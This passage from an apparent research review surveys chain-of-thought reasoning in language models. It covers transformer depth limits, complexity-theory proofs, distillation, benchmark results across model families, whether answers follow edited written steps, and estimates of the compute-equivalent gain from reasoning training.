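Xin measured how often that happens by putting a wrong arrangement into the models' own solutions and having them continue. No model returned to the correct sequence in more than 6% of cases. But errors in the box task are hard to notice, because the wrong arrangement was still a possible one. A model could detect it only by redoing all the earlier swaps. In a word problem, a wrong number often conflicts with the question. Xin cites an experiment by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, who inserted errors into the mathematical solutions of 13 models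 and found that larger models lost much less accuracy. So in mathematics, larger models probably make fewer mistakes and recover more often from the ones they make.

### A fixed amount of computation per token

A model that answers directly still has to work through the problem, and the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, limits how much of that work it can do before answering. This limit, unlike compounding errors, helps explain why direct answering improved so little with size.

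A transformer does many calculations at once within each layer, but its layers run one after another because each needs the results of the one before. Each model has a fixed number of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, has 32, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 has 64. A model therefore performs the same number of successive operations before producing the next token, whether a question takes two steps or twenty. When the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input for another pass through the layers.

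Researchers can partly observe this limit inside trained models. To answer the earlier question about when the author of *Frankenstein* was born, the model has to identify Mary Shelley before it can look up her birth year. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes experiments in which early layers find the linking fact and later layers use it. In many of the failures, the model found the linking fact too late, leaving too few layers for the second lookup. Rerunning part of the computation could then correct the answer.

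### What theorists proved

In 2023 and 2024, three papers proved versions of this idea. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, using arithmetic modulo a prime number so that only finitely many values could occur. It proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't answer either kind of question directly at every input length unless its width grows faster than any power of that length. A transformer that writes out the working can solve both at a constant size, with five layers for the expressions and four for the equations.

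The proof compares transformers with logic circuits. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of components. The two mathematical tasks are at least as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer. The result depends on the two classes being different, which nearly all experts believe but nobody has proved. Feng and colleagues also assume that the model stores numbers with limited precision, as real models do.

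Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how many steps a model needs:

- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem on which so few steps would help.
- If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, which is a process that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input.
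- If it grows with the square of the length, the model can also work out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the class known as P.

These results also depend on conjectures, and the positive ones require an idealised attention mechanism and a slight change to the standard architecture. Merrill and Sabharwal add that some problems in P require so many steps that a large model would probably take too long to run them.

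In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute whatever a circuit with T logic gates can. Each written token records the output of one gate, and the model looks up the recorded values it needs for the next gate. They think writing a row of dots didn't help in the 2022 experiments because the dots don't record any results. Their proof allows a different transformer for each input length.

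Later research hasn't overturned this view. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, while transformers with unlimited steps can simulate any computer program.

### What a model could compute and what it does

All these theorems are about what a model could compute with some setting of its weights. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The negative results apply to inputs of unlimited length, so a particular model may still correctly answer every question that anyone asks it.

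*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) examined a related theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu that doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. For a 28-layer Qwen2.5 model, the theorem guarantees failure only once the prompt has about 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens, whereas benchmark questions have a few hundred or a few thousand.

Combining rearrangements of five items is one of the hard problems in Li and colleagues' paper, but a circuit of fixed depth can combine rearrangements of four. The theory therefore doesn't rule out solving Xin's four-box task without written steps, yet no model up to 14 billion parameters could do it reliably, even with only four swaps.

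The theorems don't explain the size threshold either, and Feng and colleagues leave the role of model size open. If a five-layer transformer can evaluate arithmetic expressions by writing steps, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM was certainly large enough to do so in principle. This suggests that small models had the capacity but lacked the right training.

Experiments with tiny models support this. Feng and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on up to a million examples that included the working, and these models were nearly perfect on all four test tasks, including systems of five equations whose solutions ran to about 500 tokens. Models with three to five layers trained only on the answers mostly scored below 60%. Another three-layer model, trained on expressions with up to 15 operations, did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

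Training a model on worked steps also gives it more information about the task, which could explain why it does better. To test this, Li and colleagues trained some models to predict the intermediate results without letting them read those results back. On three tasks that theorists believe require many successive steps, models that wrote the steps and read them back did better, and the advantage was largest for models with few layers. When the task was to combine rearrangements of five items, the models without written steps mostly scored around 20%, the rate expected from guessing.

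### Longer problems and longer solutions

If direct answering fails because it runs out of successive operations, it should get worse as problems need more steps. Kurtulush tested this by grouping 800 GSM8K problems by the number of calculations in the reference solution. A limit of 32 tokens kept the models from writing out their working in the direct condition. These are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5:

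| Calculations needed | Problems | Direct answering (%) | With written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2 | 97.9 |
| 2 to 3 | 444 | 53.8 | 94.8 |
| 4 to 6 | 294 | 18.0 | 91.5 |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1 | 92.9 |

Accuracy with direct answering drops sharply between three and four calculations, while accuracy with written steps hardly falls. Errors in the written steps still compound slightly. If the model got 97.9% of single steps right and its errors were independent, it would solve about 90% of five-step problems, close to the 91.5% it scored on problems with four to six steps. The first and last rows contain too few problems for a precise comparison.

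These scores can't separate a shortage of layers from unreliability, because errors could also compound in steps the model doesn't write down. Longer problems may also be harder to understand. Kurtulush also points out that writing steps used more inference compute, and that the experiment can't separate the effect of that compute from the effect of recording intermediate results.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, come closer to separating them. They had 25 models solve the same problems many times, then compared pairs of solutions in which a model followed the same plan but one solution had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. For 13 reasoning models from various developers, the longer solutions were 0.5 points less accurate on competition mathematics problems, which is practically no difference. When longer solutions were more accurate, the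 extra text tended to contain checks of the result rather than more detailed explanations. So writing more doesn't help by itself once the model has written the steps it needs, but checking may, perhaps because it stops errors from compounding.

### Training small models on written steps

The size threshold in 2022 applied to models that had to pick up the method from a prompt. In 2021, a much smaller model had already benefited from written steps after training on them. Kurtulush recounts that the team that created GSM8K fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on the benchmark's worked solutions, and it scored 20.6%, compared with 5.2% when they fine-tuned it to give only the final answer. Wei and colleagues later found that a GPT-3 model of about the same size did slightly worse when prompted to write steps than without them.

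People had written those solutions by hand. By the end of 2022, researchers were using large models to write them instead, an approach known as distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on the output of a larger "teacher". For *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022), the teacher was the 540-billion-parameter PaLM and the students were versions of T5, an older family of Google models. The largest student, T5 XXL, has about 11 billion parameters:

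| Training solutions from PaLM | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | With a calculator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 8.1 | not given |
| 213 | 6.3 | 12.3 |
| 1,067 | 11.2 | 20.5 |
| 5,337 | 22.0 | 38.2 |

T5 XXL did worse than the baseline when trained on only 213 solutions, much as small models did when prompted to write steps. Its score nearly tripled when it was trained on all 5,337. T5 base, which has 44 times fewer parameters, matched T5 XXL's baseline after the same training.

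The calculator results are strong evidence for compounding errors. A calculator added 16 points to the fully trained student's score, compared with less than two points for the largest PaLM in 2022. Many of the student's solutions must therefore have had the right plan but failed because of an arithmetic error.

*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) describes a way to collect the training data without anyone having to write examples for each task. The teacher writes its solutions after the instruction "Let's think step by step". A program keeps only the solutions whose final answer is correct, and the student trains on those. The filter doesn't check the reasoning, so it will let through some bad arguments that happen to reach the right answer, especially on yes-or-no questions.

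That same year, Chung and colleagues included worked steps in instruction-tuning data, as Li and colleagues note. This trains a general assistant to write steps, whereas a student model trained only on GSM8K solutions may learn little about other tasks. It also makes the gain harder to interpret, because the improvement in T5, for example, combines the effect of new weights with the effect of writing steps. Researchers later took up the separate question of whether distillation is a good use of compute.

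### Fewer parameters, but no less compute

By 2024, small models no longer needed special training on a benchmark's solutions to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. The next table compares Kurtulush's GSM8K results for three instruction-tuned models from that year with PaLM's 2022 results.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answering (%) | With written steps (%) | Difference (points, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
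| PaLM (2022) | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −1 |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39 |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | 7 billion | 23.1 | 91.1 | +68 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 8 billion | 13.8 | 73.6 | +60 |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | 32 billion | 39.9 | 93.8 | +54 |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored nine points higher than the PaLM model of the same size when both answered directly, and almost 70 points higher when both wrote steps. Writing steps helped the larger Qwen model less than the smaller one, the reverse of the 2022 pattern, because the larger model was better at answering directly and both had nearly perfect scores with steps.

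GSM8K had been public for years by then, so the newer models might have memorised some of its answers. Kurtulush therefore repeated the test on problems with changed names and numbers. All three models still gained between 60 and 65 points.

On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 74.4% to 45.7% when it wrote out reasoning steps before the code, while the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose. These scores are doubtful, so the apparent size threshold on this different task may not be real. The larger model's reported score without written reasoning is 62.2%, but the paper's own breakdown of those results by difficulty implies about 16%.

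Kurtulush attributes the lower threshold to instruction tuning. The threshold also fell because developers now train small models on far more text. Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model in Xin's study on 36 trillion tokens, or about 21,000 tokens per parameter for the 1.7-billion-parameter version. The ratio was about five for the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA model, which marked the original threshold.

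The small Qwen3 model took roughly 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, assuming six operations per parameter per token. The 2022 threshold was 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the small model used nearly three times as much training compute with one-fortieth of the parameters.

The small model does benefit from written steps. With them, the instruction-tuned version was right in 44.7% of box problems after 24 swaps. When it had to answer directly, it was right in 5% of problems with four or more swaps, compared with 4.2% from guessing. The comparison with LaMDA is loose because tracking boxes differs from solving word problems, but it suggests that much of the apparent fall in the threshold came from putting at least as much compute into smaller models.

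Training compute doesn't set a fixed threshold either. If the 6-billion-parameter model from 2021 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, as the largest GPT-3 was, its training took around 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of the 2022 threshold. It still gained 15 points because its developers fine-tuned it on worked solutions. The base version of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored only 3% after 24 swaps, so further training, which usually takes a small share of the total compute, raised the gain from zero to about 40 points.

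### Does the answer follow the written steps?

A model can write correct steps without using them, for example by working out the answer internally. Xin's study mainly concerned this possibility, because people who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought need to know whether its answer depends on that text.

The 25 models came from four open families: Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. Each model got 300 problems at each of six lengths, from 2 to 24 swaps. Xin then changed one of the states the model had written and let it continue from there.

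Suppose the boxes hold B, A, C, D and the next instruction is to swap boxes 2 and 4. The correct result is B, D, C, A. If Xin replaces the written state with C, A, B, D, a model that relies on the text will get C, D, B, A. An answer counts as following the edit only if the model applies all the remaining swaps correctly to the false state.

These are some of the results, with both base and instruction-tuned versions of the Qwen3 models. Step accuracy is the share of unedited solutions that were correct up to the point where Xin made the change.

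| Model | Step accuracy (%) | Answers that follow the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, base | 22 | 16 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, tuned | 23 | 18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, base | 53 | 38 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, tuned | 93 | 85 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 94 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 85 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 100 | 100 |

Within the Qwen3 family, the share rises along an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at about 1.07 billion parameters. That midpoint doesn't apply to other families. The 8-billion-parameter Llama followed the edit less often than the tuned 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, and a single curve for all the families fits noticeably worse.

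Xin considers capability the main factor because step accuracy predicts the results much better than size does. Across all 25 models, step accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with how often a model followed the edit. The two versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters are the same size but differ greatly in step accuracy, and they differ just as much in how often they follow the edit. From 4 billion parameters upwards, where both versions could do the task well, instruction tuning made almost no difference.

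Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because a model that can't track the boxes can't follow an edit correctly either. Xin therefore repeated the analysis on only the problems where the model's own steps had been right before the edit. The tuned 0.6-billion-parameter model then followed the edit 44% of the time instead of 18%, and the larger models still did so more often. This control doesn't fully solve the problem, because a weak model can get the early steps right and make a mistake after the edit. The small models' low scores therefore don't show that they ignored their written steps. When they failed to follow an edit, they mostly gave another wrong answer and hardly ever the correct one.

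The result may also depend on how much of the problem a model can solve without writing out steps. Lanham and colleagues had found that on many ordinary questions, larger models relied less on their written reasoning. Xin attributes this to those questions being easy enough for the larger models to answer without it. When the tuned Qwen3 models directly answered problems with only two swaps, accuracy rose from 9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 58% at 14 billion. If that ability extends to longer problems, larger models could depend less on their written steps there too.

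## 2024: The gain proves largest in mathematics and logic

By 2024, people were asking models to write out steps on almost any task that seemed to need thought. The low compute estimates of 2023 had suggested that this achieved little on ordinary exam questions, but they came from a single series of models. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues examined the question on a much larger scale by collecting other researchers' results and then running their own tests. They presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

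### Results from 110 papers

The researchers started with all 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024. They narrowed these to the 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice, then looked for experiments that tested the same model on the same dataset with and without written steps. They found 1,218 such comparisons in 110 papers, covering 264 datasets. They excluded methods that run the model several times, such as self-consistency, and models that used tools or were specially trained to write steps. If a paper tried several prompts, they used the best one for each condition.

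Sprague and colleagues then sorted the tasks into 14 categories by what each one required, without considering the scores. Written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking coin flips), 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across all the other categories, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. They don't count this small gain as a success for written steps, because direct answering might have done as well with the same inference compute, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

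Some datasets outside the three categories also showed large gains, but many of them involve calculation or logic. The largest gains were on BIG-Bench Hard, which includes a navigation task that depends on counting steps. Part of MMLU asks for a moral judgement on two scenarios at once, so the model has to combine two answers. A few datasets, such as one in which models rate dialogues, don't fit this explanation.

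### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

The 14 models in their own tests ranged from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All had instruction tuning, but none was a reasoning model. These are the average scores without examples in the prompt:

| Type of task | Direct answering (%) | With written steps (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |
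| Symbols and formal logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |

Soft reasoning means drawing conclusions from ordinary language that go beyond simple common sense, as in solving a murder mystery.

The figure for mathematics is probably too low because it includes GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which every model scored between 18% and 28%, with or without written steps. Those scores are close to guessing and surprisingly low for the strongest models, so something may have gone wrong with this test. On the other three mathematics sets, written steps added about 37 points on average.

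In the last three categories of the table, 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset showed a statistically significant gain. Of these, 26 were on MMLU or its harder version, MMLU Pro.

The comparison is valid only if the models answered directly when told to. To check, the researchers measured how many characters each model wrote before its answer. In the direct condition on GSM8K, the answer began after 22 to 37 characters on average, which is enough for a phrase such as "The answer is" but too short for a worked solution. When the models wrote out steps, the answer began after 437 to 1,048 characters on average.

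An average can hide a few long responses. On GSM8K-Hard, which has the same problems with larger numbers, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's direct answers began after 57 characters on average, compared with fewer than 12 for several other models. If a tenth of Mistral's answers came after 500 characters of working and the rest after 8, the average would be about 57. But Mistral scored only 3% when answering directly, so any responses that included working hardly affected the results.

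The differences therefore measure the gain from writing out reasoning steps rather than from the prompt, because some of these models, including Llama 3.1, already wrote steps by default when given a reasoning problem.

### The equals sign

The average gain on MMLU is a poor guide to which questions benefit. Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model's written steps would turn a wrong answer into a right one, based on the words in the question and in the steps. The most useful clue was an equals sign, and checking for that alone worked as well as the whole classifier.

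For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, questions with an equals sign in the question or the response accounted for 94% of the gain from chain-of-thought on MMLU. The abstract generalises from results like this, describing accuracy as almost identical with and without chain-of-thought unless an equals sign appears. But the share varied much more across models, from 10% for Llama 2 to 58% for GPT-4o and 94% for Llama 3.1, with a median of about 62%. On MMLU Pro, which has far more calculation, the median was about 89%.

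The gain is still concentrated in items with an equals sign in the question or the response. These made up only about a tenth of GPT-4o's MMLU questions but contributed 2.4 of its 4.2 points of improvement. That works out to about 23 points on those questions and 2 on the rest. The sign is an imperfect guide to when to ask for steps, because it often appears only in the response.

The gains by subject are consistent with this. On elementary mathematics, writing out the steps raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score from 46.8% to 88.4%. Business was among the subjects with the largest gains on MMLU Pro, because many of its questions involve sums of money.

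### Planning and execution

Solving a word problem involves deciding what to calculate and then calculating it. Sprague and colleagues separated the two steps by having models write a formal plan first. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says 48 people attended an event, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan could be a line of Python that divides 48 by 1.2. For logic problems, the plan was a list of statements in formal logic.

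The model then had to state the answer straight after the plan, or work through the plan in written steps. In a third version, a program executed the plan: a Python interpreter for mathematics and an automated theorem prover for logic. These are the scores of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in percent, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | Deductive logic (ContextHub) | Logic in everyday language (FOLIO) |
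|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1 | 12.8 | 50.0 | 69.5 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2 | 15.8 | 53.5 | 72.9 |
| Plan, then written steps | 94.7 | 49.7 | 65.5 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 96.1 | 47.8 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Plan, then program | 94.4 | 68.0 | 91.7 | 70.0 |

On GSM8K, having a plan added 3 points, and working through it added another 52. The model could therefore usually set up the calculation, and the written steps mainly helped to carry it out. A plan alone sometimes helped much more, as in the deductive logic test, where it raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 23.0% to 55.8%. But with three possible answers, 23% is worse than guessing, so part of that rise may mean only that the plan stopped the model from favouring a wrong answer.

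Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a program that executes the plan. The results on GSM8K-Hard, where the arithmetic is difficult, fit this description well, with the program scoring 20 points higher than ordinary chain of thought. But across four models and five datasets, the program won only 12 of 20 comparisons. It lost all four on FOLIO and three of four on ordinary GSM8K.

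One reason is that a program can't run a faulty plan. On FOLIO, 16.7% of the larger Llama's plans failed to run, and the researchers used random guesses as the answers to those problems. If a third of the guesses were right, the program must have got about 77% of the remaining problems right. Those problems may have been easier, so this doesn't prove that the program was better at them, but writing valid formal statements was part of the difficulty.

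### Larger models no longer gain more in mathematics

In 2022, the largest models gained the most from chain-of-thought prompting. By 2024 that was no longer true in mathematics, although larger models still gained more on soft reasoning. The table gives the gain in points for a smaller and a larger model from each developer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their models' sizes, so the table orders their models by product tier.

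| Models | Mathematics, smaller | Mathematics, larger | Soft reasoning, smaller | Soft reasoning, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion | 31.8 | 30.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 2, 7 and 72 billion | 37.6 | 34.6 | −5.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 36.8 | 26.8 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro | 28.5 | 23.1 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku and 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 20.3 | 0.7 | 8.1 |

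For Llama, the difference in mathematics is too small to mean much, because the scoring program couldn't find an answer in 10.5% of the larger model's written solutions on GSM8K. The difference is much clearer between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Both scored about 95% on GSM8K with written steps, but when answering directly, GPT-4o scored 58.8% and GPT-4o mini scored 31.8%. GPT-4o gained less because it already solved more problems without the steps and had little room to improve beyond 95%.

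In 2024, models still had much room to improve on soft reasoning, as they had on GSM8K in 2022. On the murder mysteries, writing out reasoning steps raised GPT-4o's score from 70.8% to 87.6% and GPT-4o mini's from 63.6% to 71.2%.

The weakest models also gained little in mathematics. The average gain was 7.9 points for Llama 2 and 18.0 for Mistral, both with 7 billion parameters. Across all the models, the gain in mathematics therefore rises with capability and then falls.

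### The gain as a function of capability

This kind of curve needs many models, but most families have only three to five sizes. Combining families is difficult because some use training compute much more efficiently than others. BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scored 31% on MMLU. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 took slightly less compute and scored 69%.

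Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoid this problem by measuring capability from benchmark scores. They used 77 public base models from 21 families, whose known training compute runs from about 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To predict GSM8K scores, they proceeded as follows:

1. They collected each model's scores on other standard benchmarks, such as MMLU and the HumanEval programming tasks. They left out GSM8K, since it would have made the prediction trivial.
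2. They reduced these scores to three capability scores, S₁, S₂ and S₃. Each is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores, chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation between models. In their full set of benchmarks, the first such sum explains nearly 80% of the variation and the first three explain about 97%.
3. They fitted an S-shaped curve: accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The fit determines the β weights and α. (The curve can also have a slightly lower ceiling than 100%, but this was rarely needed.)
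4. They expressed each model's combined capability as the training compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. This is possible because capability rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute within a family.

Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for answers without written steps, for chain of thought with eight worked examples, and for a vote over five chains. To test the curves, they fitted them to the 47 weaker models, up to the level of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP), and predicted the scores of the 30 stronger ones. They report that the predictions were accurate for all three methods and more reliable than predictions from model size or training compute.

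This is good evidence that the benefit of written steps doesn't appear suddenly at some model size, because it could be predicted from weaker models' results. The gain from written steps also grew much more with capability than the further gain from voting did.

General knowledge and programming had more weight in the curves with chain of thought than without it, which suggests that these abilities matter for chain of thought. Microsoft's Phi models, trained partly on synthetic text, began to benefit at a lower level of capability than other families, but their gain then grew more slowly. DeepSeek's programming models showed a similar pattern. So even on a common scale of capability, the training data affects when chain of thought starts to help.

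An invented example shows how the compute-equivalent gain follows from two S-shaped curves. Both start at z = −3, and each tenfold increase in compute raises z by 1 for direct answering and by 2 with written steps.

| Training compute | Direct answering (%) | With written steps (%) | Difference (points) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 12 | 27 | 15 | 10 |
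| 100 | 27 | 73 | 46 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 95 | 45 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 73 | 99 | 26 | 10,000 |

The difference in points rises and then falls, much as it did in mathematics across the 14 models. The compute-equivalent gain keeps rising, because direct answering needs more and more compute to catch up. The benchmark may have become too easy to measure the difference, so the strongest models' smaller gains in points in 2024 don't show that written steps had become worth less training compute.

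Ruan and colleagues didn't publish compute-equivalent gains. Their method could produce them, but only as far as performance with direct answering keeps following its curve. The method also assumes that test questions haven't leaked into the training data and that all models in a family are equally efficient.

### What the task profile means for compute estimates

The two Llama 3.1 models allow a rough estimate of the gain for each type of task. Ruan and colleagues list 15 trillion training tokens for both sizes of Llama 3. If the same holds for Llama 3.1, the larger model took 8.75 times as much training compute. The gains below use the same lower bounds and interpolation as the earlier estimates for PaLM, and are not published figures.

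| Type of task | 8 billion, direct (%) | 8 billion, with steps (%) | 70 billion, direct (%) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 72.9 | 73.4 | 84.2 | 1.1 |
| Soft reasoning | 55.0 | 56.2 | 65.7 | 1.3 |
| Knowledge | 70.1 | 74.1 | 82.4 | 2.0 |
| Symbols and formal logic | 34.8 | 51.6 | 49.0 | Over 8.75 |
| Mathematics | 16.0 | 47.8 | 24.9 | Over 8.75 |

The same two models show low gains on some tasks and high gains on others, so an average of the last column would describe none of these tasks. This supports the view that the two 2023 estimates differed mainly because they covered different tasks.

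The gain is also larger in mathematics within a single benchmark. The smaller Llama's gain is about 2 on MMLU overall, but over 8.75 on elementary mathematics, where the smaller model with steps outscored the larger one without them, 88.4% to 82.3%. On the mathematics questions in MMLU Pro, the two scores were almost equal, at 44.8% and 44.5%, so the gain is about 9. These are among the subjects where steps helped most, so these gains are at the upper end of the range.

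### Tasks on which written steps lower accuracy

Several of the 14 models did worse on commonsense questions when they wrote out their reasoning steps, but some of these losses probably come from the scoring. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 74.9% to 68.5% on one set of multiple-choice questions. The scoring program found no answer in 8.6% of the model's responses with steps, compared with 1.1% of its direct answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 5.2 points on questions about everyday physics, and 4.6% of its responses with steps had no readable answer.

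Chain-of-thought prompting also lowered the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2's score from 69.0% to 56.3% on questions that combine facts from several texts. The scoring program could read every answer, so unreadable answers don't explain this drop.

Whether written steps help or hurt can also depend on whether the prompt includes a worked example. In one soft-reasoning task, models read a story about a group of people and assign them to jobs. Without examples in the prompt, written steps lowered the scores of 10 of the 14 models, and Microsoft's Phi-3 Small lost 14.4 points. With one worked example, steps raised the scores of six of the nine models tested, and Phi-3 Small gained 19.6 points. Sprague and colleagues think the example made the complicated final step clearer.

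Worked examples can also fail to help with harder problems. Pan and colleagues describe a study of Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, in which written steps helped only when the examples closely resembled the test problems. The gain shrank quickly once the problems became more complex than those in the examples.

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* tested models on tasks where people do worse when they deliberate, and found three kinds on which chain of thought also harmed the models. On one of these, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview had 36.3% lower accuracy than GPT-4o did when it wasn't asked for steps. Because these are different models, the comparison can't separate the effect of writing steps from the effect of training a model to reason.

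## 2024 to 2026: What training models to reason is worth in compute

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024. Earlier models wrote out steps because a prompt asked for them or because their training data contained worked solutions. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve o1's chains of thought, so it writes a long one before every answer. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gives few details, but the usual method needs only problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several chains of thought for each problem, and the program checks only the final answers, so nobody has to judge the individual steps. Training then changes the weights to make chains like the successful ones more probable.

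According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the first one fails. These habits make longer chains worth writing, because a mistake early in the chain no longer has to ruin the answer. The announcement gives these scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, vote over 64 answers | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
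| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 13.4 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 50.6 | 56.1 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.3 | not given | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.0 | not given | 92.3 | 90.8 |

o1 also uses much more inference compute than GPT-4o, but that alone can't explain its lead. A vote over 64 answers takes about 64 times as much inference compute as one answer, and it raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only 4 points. A single answer from o1 scored 65 points higher.

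### Epoch AI's estimate

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI converted gains like these into training compute. They asked how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a family of models without reasoning training, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and collect each model's training compute C and its score on one benchmark.
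2. Fit an S-shaped curve through these points. A simple version is score = σ(a + b log₁₀ C), where σ is the function used earlier for such curves and the fit determines a and b.
3. Read the curve backwards to find C′, the compute at which it reaches the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide C′ by the training compute of the model from which the reasoning model probably came.

Comparing o1-high (o1 set to high reasoning effort) with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 9. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for other versions of o1 and for its successor, o3. They also used two mathematics benchmarks, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of AIME-style problems. Overall, they estimate a gain of around 10 for early reasoning models.

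Ho and Berg think the extra training most likely added less than 20% to the total compute. Even at 20%, a ninefold gain would be 7.5 times the gain from the same increase in pre-training compute.

As with the estimates for prompting, the result depends heavily on the curve's steepness. If GPT-4o lies on the curve, halving b squares the gain, so 9 would become 81. In OpenAI's announcement, o1 beat GPT-4o by 26.7 points on GPQA Diamond, so the published gain of 9 implies that the curve rises by roughly 28 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI's trend across many developers rises by only about 12 points. At that rate, o1's lead would be worth about 170 times the compute.

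Neither slope isolates the effect of compute. OpenAI trained its later GPT models with more compute, but also with better data and methods. Fitting a curve to their scores attributes all of the improvement to compute, which makes the curve too steep and the estimated gain too low. Ho and Berg mention this risk. The high estimates have a different problem. They describe training runs that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text to pre-train a model with orders of magnitude more compute than the largest ones of 2025.

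### Which model came before the reasoning model

The fourth step of the calculation requires knowing which model the developer started from, and developers don't always disclose this. For example, o3 may have been trained from GPT-4.1, a later model than GPT-4o. In that case, o3's gain over GPT-4o also includes any improvements OpenAI made between those two models.

Ho and Berg had trouble finding other model families to check. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models for a good curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Google's Gemini had no compute estimates. DeepSeek had also trained V3, the obvious baseline for its reasoning model R1, partly on the output of an earlier version of R1, so the baseline had already learned from a reasoning model.

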